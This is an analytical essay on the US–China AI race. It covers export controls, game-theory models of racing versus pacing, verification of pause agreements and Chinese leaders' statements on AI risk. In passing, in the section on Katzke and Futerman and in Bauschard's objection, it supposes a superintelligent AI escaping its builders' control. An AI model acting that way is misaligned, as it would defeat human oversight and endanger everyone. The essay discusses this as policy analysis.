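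Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that Beijing's policy has moved back and forth between favoring growth and favoring control since 2017, depending on how the leadership rated China's technology and economy. If so, Beijing will probably be less willing to restrain its AI companies when it thinks its technology is weak. Export controls could therefore discourage AI regulation in China, a risk their American supporters seldom consider.

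### Why safety talk can sound like containment

Washington began blocking China's access to the most advanced chip-making machines three years before the chip ban. So Chinese listeners have some reason to ask who would benefit when people in the United States propose that everyone slow down for safety.

Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, each of which could buy up to 75,000, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing. The three Fudan researchers reported Chinese fears that someone might tamper with the chips or install a backdoor on the way. They thought Beijing would also see the terms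 as an American claim to authority over the supply chain. Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips when they wrote. The researchers called the chip issue the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in talks about AI. By that standard, an American offer of a safety dialogue would be insincere if Washington tightened the chip controls in the same month.

Beijing caused some of the delay. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote that Beijing had stalled earlier H200 purchases while officials argued over whether the chips would deepen China's dependence. "Development boosters" wanted the computing power, while "security hawks" would accept American chips only as a short-term bridge. Chinese AI companies have been short of chips for years, so each refusal slows them down. Beijing has therefore shown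 that it will accept somewhat slower AI development for the sake of independence, but not that it will do so for safety.

Limits on access to American models have had a similar effect. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, according to Lee, Chinese officials at first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting out Chinese users. Later they worried that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. Being excluded thus gave Beijing a practical reason to discuss rules on cyberattacks.

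Anthropic published its *2028* paper on 14 May, in the middle of the summit. The Fudan researchers accurately summarized it as a call for measures to slow China's AI development. In September, when the company's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down, anyone in Beijing who remembered the paper could easily have taken the request as a more polite attempt to slow China.

Chinese academics had voiced this kind of suspicion before the current round of talks. Zhu and Su (2023), in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, wrote that developed countries such as the United States and those of Europe used "soft rules" to build their own advantage. They were discussing military AI, and the rules were voluntary principles on its responsible use.

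In July 2026 the columnist Chen Xia applied the same reasoning to the coming Washington summit. Chen expected "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on chips, according to Asia Times. Chen believed the United States wanted global rules that would keep other nations at a permanent disadvantage, and that its policy of containment would become more obvious after the November elections. The weak agreement in September and the new chip rule in November matched Chen's predictions, though Washington remained interested in talks.

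The suspicion about American motives is reasonable, but it is a weaker argument against slowing down, because a self-interested government can still be right about a danger. Chinese critics have a stronger case when they object to the terms, since even an equal pause would let the United States keep its lead. The Governance Initiative anticipates this objection. It states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, according to the Chinese text on Secrss, an information security site. That principle rules out limits on China alone, but it is compatible with limits that apply to every country.

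Many Chinese scholars want to cooperate. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, partly blame the difficulty of cooperating on comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. They argue that people who make the comparison tend to overlook how differently the two technologies work and spread, and to picture the United States and China as the Cold War superpowers, forgetting that other countries matter. Su and Jia want governance that fits AI's own characteristics, as a basis for global cooperation on safety.

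The Fudan researchers distrust the American terms for chips, yet they recommend shared safety baselines because both governments have an interest in keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences goes further and thinks safety should come first in any work on superintelligence. A People's Daily commentator interviewed him, and China Daily printed excerpts in *Superintelligence development* (2026) under the motto "better slow than sorry", with a note that his views were not necessarily the newspaper's. The interview shows that a Chinese scientist can argue for slowing down in state media, but not that anyone in the leadership agrees.

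### Catching up and staying ahead

The Chinese argument seems to apply however large the gap with the United States, whereas the American one depends on a small lead. When China was far behind, its planners wanted to move fast to catch up. By March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on the Arena benchmark, according to figures the Fudan researchers took from Stanford University. Meicen Sun, an information scientist, told MIT FutureTech that Chinese policymakers five years earlier had mainly hoped not to fall too far behind. Researchers now saw confidence in the new plan, but China's planners still wanted to accelerate, so weakness cannot be the whole reason for their haste.

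The case in Washington depends heavily on a forecast of what China would do with a lead, while Chinese writers can point to what the United States has already done with its lead in chips. This makes their claim of hostile American intent easier to document, but US conduct on chips is little evidence of how either country would behave with far more capable AI.

Chinese officials put more emphasis on using AI widely, and American ones on having the best models. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June 2026 that the country's greatest advantage "was never about building the largest model" but lay in having more factories, industries and cost-conscious business owners. But the contrast is easy to exaggerate. Chorzempa found striking similarities between the five-year plan and Trump's Action Plan. Both plans described AI as crucial to strategic competition, called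 for its faster development and spread, and favoured openly published models despite the safety risks. He saw the biggest difference in the role of the state, which the White House wanted to shrink and Beijing to enlarge.

Beijing promotes Chinese technology by making it the cheaper choice. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, wrote in the DigiChina forum that the Finance Ministry had proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had up to half their electricity costs covered. The model developer Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the proposal was final, because public contracts in effect required it.

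Self-reliance is, in principle, a less threatening goal than dominance, because both countries could make their own chips but they cannot both have the "unquestioned and unchallenged" supremacy that Trump demanded. But China's aims go beyond self-reliance. Its planners wanted in 2017 to make it the world's leading centre of AI innovation, and Chinese companies now compete for users worldwide by giving their models away. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US commission that proposed the AGI programme, that developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Good models also make other governments more willing to listen to Chinese diplomats. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), Beijing's bid to lead global AI governance would gain little support without them.

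### Is Beijing racing for human-level AI?

If Beijing mainly wants AI in its factories, then Washington is the only government in the race to AGI that the Review Commission described. Much of the planning record supports this view. In 2017, planners mentioned AGI only once, in a list of research topics, according to a newsletter article copied on the site Personal Learnings. In 2026 they encouraged researchers to "explore" paths towards AGI (探索通用人工智能发展路径), and that year's government work report did not mention it. The writer Johanna Costigan pointed out in the DigiChina forum that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, means "general-purpose" AI and does not imply a humanlike mind. She concluded that Beijing considers AGI worth pursuing but does not want to stake the future on it.

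Kyle Chan, who doubts that the two countries are in the same race, wrote for Brookings in March 2026 that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. He noted exceptions, including DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive, who do talk about AGI. A writer in the policy journal American Affairs warned against treating the Chinese emphasis on open models and applications as a fallback, since it may reflect a sincere and different idea of what the contest is about.

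The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces AGI through local government programmes from 2020 onwards, beginning with the city of Beijing, and into the targets of AI Plus. It describes a single strategy in which frontier breakthroughs are meant to secure control of general intelligence, while wide adoption is meant to earn money and political support. If so, China could focus on using AI in factories and still be racing to build AGI. After the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 joined the leading models in 2026, an article in The Wire China said it was a misconception that China was "not AGI-pilled", or not convinced that AGI matters.

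We can infer from the strength of these models what Chinese companies can do, and perhaps what their founders want. We can infer less about the state's aims, because it may be content to let companies chase AGI without making it a national goal. The local programmes are better evidence of the state's aims, but Chinese local governments often adopt fashionable terms to attract money.

The planning documents cannot settle the dispute, partly because of the chip shortage. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst, attributed the 2026 plan's emphasis on using computing power efficiently to American export controls. Planners who badly wanted AGI but lacked the chips to train the largest models would also stress efficiency and applications, so their plan might look much like one written by planners with no interest in AGI. Beijing's hesitation over buying H200 chips is more revealing, and suggests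 that it was not rushing to build AGI in the spring of 2026. Washington had approved sales of up to about 750,000 of the chips in all, and a government in a rush would presumably have taken as many as it could get.

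## Does the argument from the rival hold?

Officials in both capitals predict that the rival would keep going if their own side slowed down, and they judge that a rival's lead would be worse than the extra danger of hurrying. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when these claims imply that a country should race. It can't show whether the claims are true, but a fair amount of evidence from 2026 bears on that.

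### How rivals trade safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model of an AI race that later papers still cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, so taking precautions lowers the score. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works is equal to the team's safety level, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

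Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. A team with zero enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety level slightly is more likely to finish first, but its AI is also more likely to go wrong if it wins. Finishing first matters more to a team the more it dislikes the others. When no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, the two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(e × n), where μ is how much skill matters, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. If that figure is above 1, they balance at complete safety. More teams or more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. A larger μ makes it safer, because cutting safety helps a team little when skill decides most of the outcome.

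Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information adds to the danger. For two teams with μ = 1 and full enmity, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and 67% if each team knows its own skill, whether or not it also knows the other's. If enmity falls to 0.5, teams that know no one's skill take no risks, but the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own skill and 42% if skills are public. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, as does a leading team that learns a rival is close behind.

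These percentages are not forecasts. But politicians in both countries often say the gap is narrow, and if the model is roughly right, such talk makes both sides less careful.

### A worked example with two governments

A simpler example, with illustrative numbers, shows when racing is the better choice. Two governments each decide whether to race or pace.

- A government values its own win at 1, a disaster at 0 and the rival's win at v. In the terms of the earlier model, v is 1 minus enmity.
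- If there is no disaster, a government that races alone wins 90% of the time. If both race or both pace, each wins 50% of the time.
- The risk of disaster is 5% if both pace, 20% if only one races and 25% if both race.

If v is 0.2 and both governments pace, each has an expected value of 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.57. The table gives one government's expected value for every combination. In its last row, v is still 0.2, but the risk of disaster rises to 60% if one government races and 80% if both do.

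| Assumptions | Both pace | It races, rival paces | It paces, rival races | Both race | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.2 | 0.570 | 0.736 | 0.224 | 0.450 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| v = 0.7 | 0.808 | 0.776 | 0.584 | 0.638 | Stag hunt |
| v = 0.9 | 0.903 | 0.792 | 0.728 | 0.713 | Pacing always better |
| v = 0.2, higher risks | 0.570 | 0.368 | 0.112 | 0.120 | Stag hunt |

With v at 0.2, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the rival paces, racing brings 0.736 instead of 0.570, and if the rival races, it brings 0.450 instead of 0.224. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both race and get 0.450, although both would prefer the 0.570 from pacing together. Neither can rely on the other's promise to pace unless breaking it carries a penalty.

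With v at 0.7, each government does best by matching its rival, pacing if the rival paces and racing if it races. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather have a share of the stag, but a hunter who expects to be deserted goes after the hare. Two governments in this position would likewise prefer that both pace, but they may still race out of mistrust.

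The example changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when v rises above about 0.62. Above about 0.86, pacing is the better choice whatever the rival does. When v is 0.9, a government loses so little from the rival's win that it should pace even if the rival races.

The last row matters most for the United States and China. Neither government likes the other any better than in the first row, but each thinks racing is far more dangerous, and that alone turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the last row, a government should pace if it is at least 4% sure that the other will, compared with 63% when v is 0.7 and the risks are the original ones. The threshold is so low because a government gains almost nothing by racing if the other races too.

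But both governments have to believe in the higher risk. If one still believes the original figures, it will race regardless. The other, knowing this, will race too, even if it expects a catastrophe. A credible admission of risk therefore has strategic value, because it shows the rival that the government making it believes in the higher risk.

The example leaves out a great deal, including that real governments can change speed more than once and that one of these two is ahead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two companies that adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once capabilities get ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they study. When it is moderate, either racing or pacing can be stable, and when it is high, only pacing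 is. Faster progress on safety also favours pacing. Fudenberg and Koh were writing about profit-seeking companies, but they think their results might apply to the United States and China.

People don't always follow these calculations. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but also added to a risk that was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Unsafe development could result from fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour or participants' own early choices, not just from their appetite for risk. Each participant's risk affected only that participant, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit both countries, so the experiment is only a loose guide to how governments would act.

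### How far behind is China?

The argument from the rival assumes a close race, and on general ability the race is close. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models that anyone can download with the best proprietary models on public sale, by finding the first proprietary model to reach each downloadable model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the proprietary models.

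Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because there was no new Chinese release to reset it. Companies in either country may also have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. The comparison therefore gives a fair idea of what the public can use, but is less reliable for what the laboratories have.

China is further behind in cybersecurity, which matters more for the military version of the argument. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which the research group Epoch AI dates to October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best downloadable model on cyber tasks, matched the scores proprietary models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading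 Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this as narrower than the six to ten months it found through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

Analysts also disagree about how much weight to give benchmark scores. When the original Kimi K3 came out in July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from the six to nine that people had been debating. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at no less than four months and probably six, because the model seemed better on benchmarks than in practice. He added that the months were "denser now", meaning that AI improves more in each month than it used to. A three-month lead may therefore be a bigger advantage in 2026 than it was in 2024.

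These figures support the premise that China is close behind, but they do not justify refusing to slow down at all. A country with a three-month lead can slow down for part of that time and still be ahead. Amodei, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), says American companies can slow down by as much as they are ahead and no more.

Bauschard, who writes about education and debate, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it would mean for either country to lead. A company can fall from first to second within a month. A lead matters strategically when it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as disabling an opponent's weapons with cyberattacks. Benchmarks don't measure that kind of lead. The closest measure is the gap in cybersecurity, which is the wider one.

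### Would China slow down if America did?

China might slow down even without an agreement. If Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to American models, research and chips, an American slowdown would leave them less to build on.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how large this effect could be. A country that is behind advances partly through its own research and partly through *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion weakens as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. So if the leader stops, the follower takes longer to catch up than its lag suggests. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind when the leader stops and takes 12 months to catch up. At the start, 81% of its progress comes from diffusion.

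Gan derived the 81% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements of China. He took the scenario's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time and calculated what share of diffusion would make the two consistent. If the true catch-up time is shorter, an American pause could not safely last as long.

Direct evidence on copying is patchy. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that by September 2026, US federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts told Fortune that China's progress also came from laboratories using their limited computing power more efficiently. Mowshowitz's judgement that Kimi K3 was "somewhat distilled" is compatible with the account in Interconnects of a Chinese laboratory scaling up known methods well.

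The US government and the American laboratories are now running something like an experiment on this question. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how they moved in November 2026 to cut off Chinese companies' access to smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models all at once. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the companies' prospects as dire. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind.

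If that happens, it will suggest that China depended heavily on the United States. It will be hard to tell whether the loss of chips or of model outputs did more damage, since the companies are losing both at once. If the gap instead stays at three months despite the restrictions, the case for a unilateral American slowdown will be weaker than Gan's example implies.

Restrictions and pacing can also work together. Gan finds that cutting either the follower's own research or the diffusion that reaches it means the follower takes longer to catch up, which gives the leader more room to go slowly. Anthropic has argued for a longer lead for much the same reason. But new restrictions would add to Beijing's distrust of any American offer to slow down together.

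### The critics and the best replies to them

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, claims that the US–China race began as a fiction, a claim quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. If he is right, the prediction about what China would do if America slowed down starts from a false picture of what China is doing now. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In The Wire China, he added that American companies use talk of the race to ask for new energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data.

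Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the race narrative reached the White House. After the release of ChatGPT, three forecasts about technology became popular among American policy people: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. None of these forecasts was about China, but together with the existing rivalry they produced a strategy of stopping China from reaching AGI first.

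American officials may have been sincere. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes journalists who spoke privately with President Biden's senior advisers and reported that every conversation came back to China. The journalists found the advisers more preoccupied with China in private than in public.

A better reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that even if Beijing is not trying to build AGI, a point on which experts disagree, a government only three months behind can change its mind late. If American companies paused near a decisive threshold and Chinese leaders saw what lay beyond it, those leaders could decide to cross it using laboratories that already exist. American planners therefore have to worry about what China could do as well as what it wants. This is a stronger reason to watch Chinese laboratories closely and keep the ability to restart American development than to go at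 full speed now.

If the race is mainly among American companies, Washington could do a good deal about it alone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three companies going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This would take 18 months if they competed, and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research. A company that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would only partly match its slowdown.

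But a domestic rule can backfire while a foreign rival is still racing. In his paper on agreements, Gan tests a ceiling on monthly risk that makes the leading country's own laboratories safer. The ceiling slows them mostly near the end, when AI is most capable, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage and the total risk to the world rises. Spreading the delay more evenly avoids some of this. Gan's result is probably the best form of the argument from the rival, because it concerns total risk rather than who wins.

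Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, attack the argument from the inside. They accept, for the sake of discussion, that artificial superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. On those assumptions, they argue, racing is reckless for three reasons:

- **War.** If one country is about to become able to disarm all others, a nuclear-armed rival has grounds to attack its data centres first, perhaps with cyber weapons or a limited strike.
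- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it. It would be decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when control is hardest.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own fellow citizens, so an American victory might end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for a stag hunt. They expect each government to hold back if it believes the other will.

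They also give an example that shows why the argument from the rival is so persuasive. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. It should go ahead, despite the danger to humanity. This conclusion assumes that the 20% is fixed. If an agreement could bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, the United States would be safer holding back.

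In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then reject it, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

A defender of racing can challenge the step from "dangerous" to "stag hunt". If superintelligence is decisive, a rival's win is nearly as bad as a disaster, so v is close to zero. With v at zero in the worked example, a government would still race against a rival that paces unless it thought a lone racer had at least a 47% chance of causing a disaster. Few officials have suggested that they believe the chance is that high. Katzke and Futerman can answer that war and tyranny count as disasters too, which raises the total. They would still have to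 convince both governments, and their readers may find the decisive advantage easier to believe in than the dangers that come with it.

Other defenders don't claim that staying ahead would bring a decisive advantage. Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line, and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues from the opposing side that neither country can achieve true technological dominance. *The Manhattan Trap* is weaker against this view, but anyone who holds it also has less reason to accept a large risk of catastrophe to stay ahead.

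Bauschard argues that Amodei's version is inconsistent because it warns that AI may escape human control, yet assumes the same systems would obey the Chinese Communist Party. This is a little unfair, since Amodei also expects Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that he says American companies are trying to prevent. But the objection does apply to anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would certainly result in Chinese domination. If Chinese laboratories are careless, some of the danger in a Chinese lead is an accident that would also harm China, so Beijing has its own reasons to avoid it.

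### Slowing alone, on a condition, or together

Opponents of a slowdown usually describe it as *unilateral pacing*, in which one country slows down regardless of what the other does. The argument from the rival is strongest against this policy, but even here it only limits how long the slowdown can last, to somewhere between three months (Raschka's comparison) and 12 months (Gan's example).

Under *conditional pacing*, a government offers to slow down if the other does, and to speed up again if it doesn't. This largely answers the argument from the rival, which is about what happens if China keeps going. If Beijing refuses, the United States has lost little and has learned that China won't slow down, which US officials now only assume. A believable offer may be enough if the rivalry is a stag hunt, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would like to accept the offer and then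 cheat. But governments deal with each other repeatedly, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of racing later can keep both sides slow now.

*Mutual pacing* means that both countries slow down under agreed terms and can check on each other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Agreeing on the terms is harder than agreeing on the principle, because Chinese writers fear a freeze that would preserve the American lead.

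Fudenberg and Koh's calculations suggest that the fear is reasonable. In their stable form of pacing, the company behind always runs at full speed until it catches up. The leader goes as far ahead of safety knowledge as it thinks worthwhile, then waits until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. If the same held for countries, the United States should expect to give up its lead to get a stable slowdown. Neither Amodei nor the White House has proposed this.

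In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the same difficulty. They argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to win a mutual one. Throttling presumably means holding back China's AI development with chip controls and similar restrictions. Under the bargain in their subtitle, China would agree to "pacing" in exchange for the United States easing the pressure.

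In the worked example, with v at 0.2, China gains by racing while the United States paces, because it then wins 90% of the time. For the threat to work, throttling would have to cut that chance to below about 64%, so that China did better by pacing too. That may be achievable if the chip controls work as their supporters hope. But the threat doesn't reduce Washington's own incentive to race while China paces, so Beijing would want comparable leverage over the United States.

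To work, a threat must also give its target a way to avoid or end the penalty. Washington did not make its November rule on remote access to chips conditional on Chinese conduct on AI safety, so Chinese officials have little reason to think that slowing down would get the rule lifted.

### How each side could check

If the two governments agreed to pace, each would worry that the other was still developing in secret. Katzke and Futerman are not very worried about this, because training a superintelligence with current methods would take enormous data centres that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could supplement the satellite evidence. They also argue that checks needn't be perfect. In a stag hunt, a government should keep to the deal as long as it is confident enough that the other side is doing so, and the worse the race looks, the less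 confidence it needs. The 4% in the last row of the example is an extreme case.

But inspectors who see enough to catch a cheat may also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this point from political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who consider it the main reason arms control is rare. The problem is worst for technologies that armies and civilians use in the same form. Ordinary AI is one of these, so Katzke and Futerman doubt that arms control for AI in general would succeed. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because a project to build it would stand out from other uses of AI and nothing in the economy would depend on it yet. They concede that this would change if companies could spread training over many small sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required.

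Limits on large training runs would also leave smaller research projects unrestricted. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore combines limits on training with restrictions on research, and calls for chips to be gathered where inspectors can monitor them. It recommends that governments start tracking AI hardware and sharing the locations of major data centres now, so that restraint is possible if they ever want it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check on the research itself, and warns that such studies could also help people evade the restrictions.

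*The Closing Window* proposes that the two governments also exchange updates on what their unreleased models can do. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests this could be dangerous, because its teams took more risks when they knew each other's strength. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain because a cheat can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and can never respond, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can change speed as soon as they see the other move. Exchanging this information is therefore safer under a deal that lets each side respond than during an uncontrolled race.

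An agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time. In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips during a pause, so the longer the pause lasted, the faster a government that secretly broke it could reach the old frontier. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years it would need less than six. The other side would have less time to find out and respond, so it would need closer monitoring, which would eventually cost more than the agreement was worth.

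In Gan's main example, that point comes after about 19 months. If both countries also commit to verified safety research, the agreement lasts about 25 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, almost 32. If monitoring costs twice as much, they never reach an agreement. Gan assumed the payoffs and costs behind these figures, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the numbers. The effect is also stronger between closely matched countries. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. China's shortage of chips, which Beijing resents, would therefore make an agreement easier to police in its first years.

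The AI Futures Project has proposed a verified US–China pause from 2035 to 2040. Inspectors would count chips, and training would be allowed only in audited data centres. Even if monitoring cost half as much, the agreement in Gan's example would break down more than two years before such a pause was due to end. A limit on new data centres would presumably help, because growth in computing power shortens the time to respond.

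## What have Chinese leaders said about risk and brakes?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared developing AI to driving on an expressway. He said a driver would "not feel safe to step on the gas pedal" without being sure that the brake worked, according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). Westerners who think Beijing takes AI risk seriously have quoted the remark ever since.

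Ding was one of the seven men on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body. His audience was mostly foreign executives and politicians. Cao (2025), in *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*, reported that Ding was answering questions from Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder. Cao's English version of the remark is "we can't confidently press the accelerator", and the newsletter Geopolitechs has "cannot confidently step on the accelerator". In both translations, good brakes come before speed.

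### Brakes that let a car go faster

Ding was talking about brakes as equipment that lets a car go faster safely. He did not say that China was slowing its AI development or intended to, so his remark does not commit China to a policy of pacing.

Taken literally, though, the comparison implies that a driver who doubts the brakes should go slowly until somebody has tested them. This is close to the argument for pacing frontier AI, since developers cannot yet show that they could correct or stop a much more capable system. Ding avoided this conclusion by adding that China already had "robust regulatory systems" and was confident of managing AI well, which implies that the brakes already work and China need not slow down.

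Xi Jinping presented safety and speed as going together when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said China was improving its laws and ethical rules so that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*).

The rest of Ding's answer has received less attention but was more unusual. He warned that "disorderly competition" between countries would become a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore, and said China would not "engage in excessive international competition". He wanted the United Nations to take the central role in governing AI, and cited its experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity. So he described the race as a risk and compared AI with technologies that can kill on a huge scale. But he did not specify how AI might cause a catastrophe,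 so his answer reaches only step 1, general words about risk, on the five-step scale of acknowledgement.

### Xi and Li in 2025

On 25 April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the party's 24-member leadership body, that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with unprecedented opportunities, according to CSET's translation of the state media summary. He told officials to speed up new laws and build systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

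Xi's remarks to the Politburo are better evidence of Chinese thinking than the Davos remark, because he was instructing the people who run the country. The session was the Politburo's first on AI since October 2018. Leaders use such sessions partly to send signals to lower officials and build consensus, according to a scholar quoted in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). But the remarks aren't evidence of what Xi says in private, since Xinhua published a summary that foreigners were bound to read.

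Xi's warning takes up one paragraph of the summary, and in another he urged the party to "win superiority" in AI. Three months earlier, Ding had assured foreigners that China would stay out of excessive competition. The two statements are compatible, since a country can compete without competing excessively, but the domestic message emphasized winning rather than restraint.

The newsletter ChinaTalk called DeepSeek's success that winter the "obvious answer" to why the Politburo had returned to AI. Another newsletter, AI Safety in China, found little new in the session's themes but took it as a strong signal that the leadership was paying more attention to both development and safety. If DeepSeek was the reason for the session, the leaders were responding to a Chinese success rather than to an accident or a scientist's warning.

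Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranking member of the party leadership, spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. He said that AI's risks had drawn widespread attention and that finding a balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society", in AFP's translation. His audience included the Chinese AI industry as well as foreign guests. He also worried that AI would become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation to prevent that.

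### "Always under human control"

Xi's most repeated phrase about AI is that it must remain under human control. He used it at the White House on 24 September 2026, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, wrote that it echoed speakers at the UN Security Council a day earlier. But China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already asked developers in October 2023 to ensure that AI always stays under human control, and Xi had said much the same in Shanghai two months before his trip to Washington.

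In that Shanghai speech, Xi asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and called for AI to be a "trusted tool". He said governments should prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control, then immediately added that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He did not mention the United States, but the objection is a standard Chinese complaint about export controls.

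At a public ceremony in Washington before his talks with Trump, Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to develop AI for good and keep it under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In the private talks, he repeated the point about control and said the two countries should "not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

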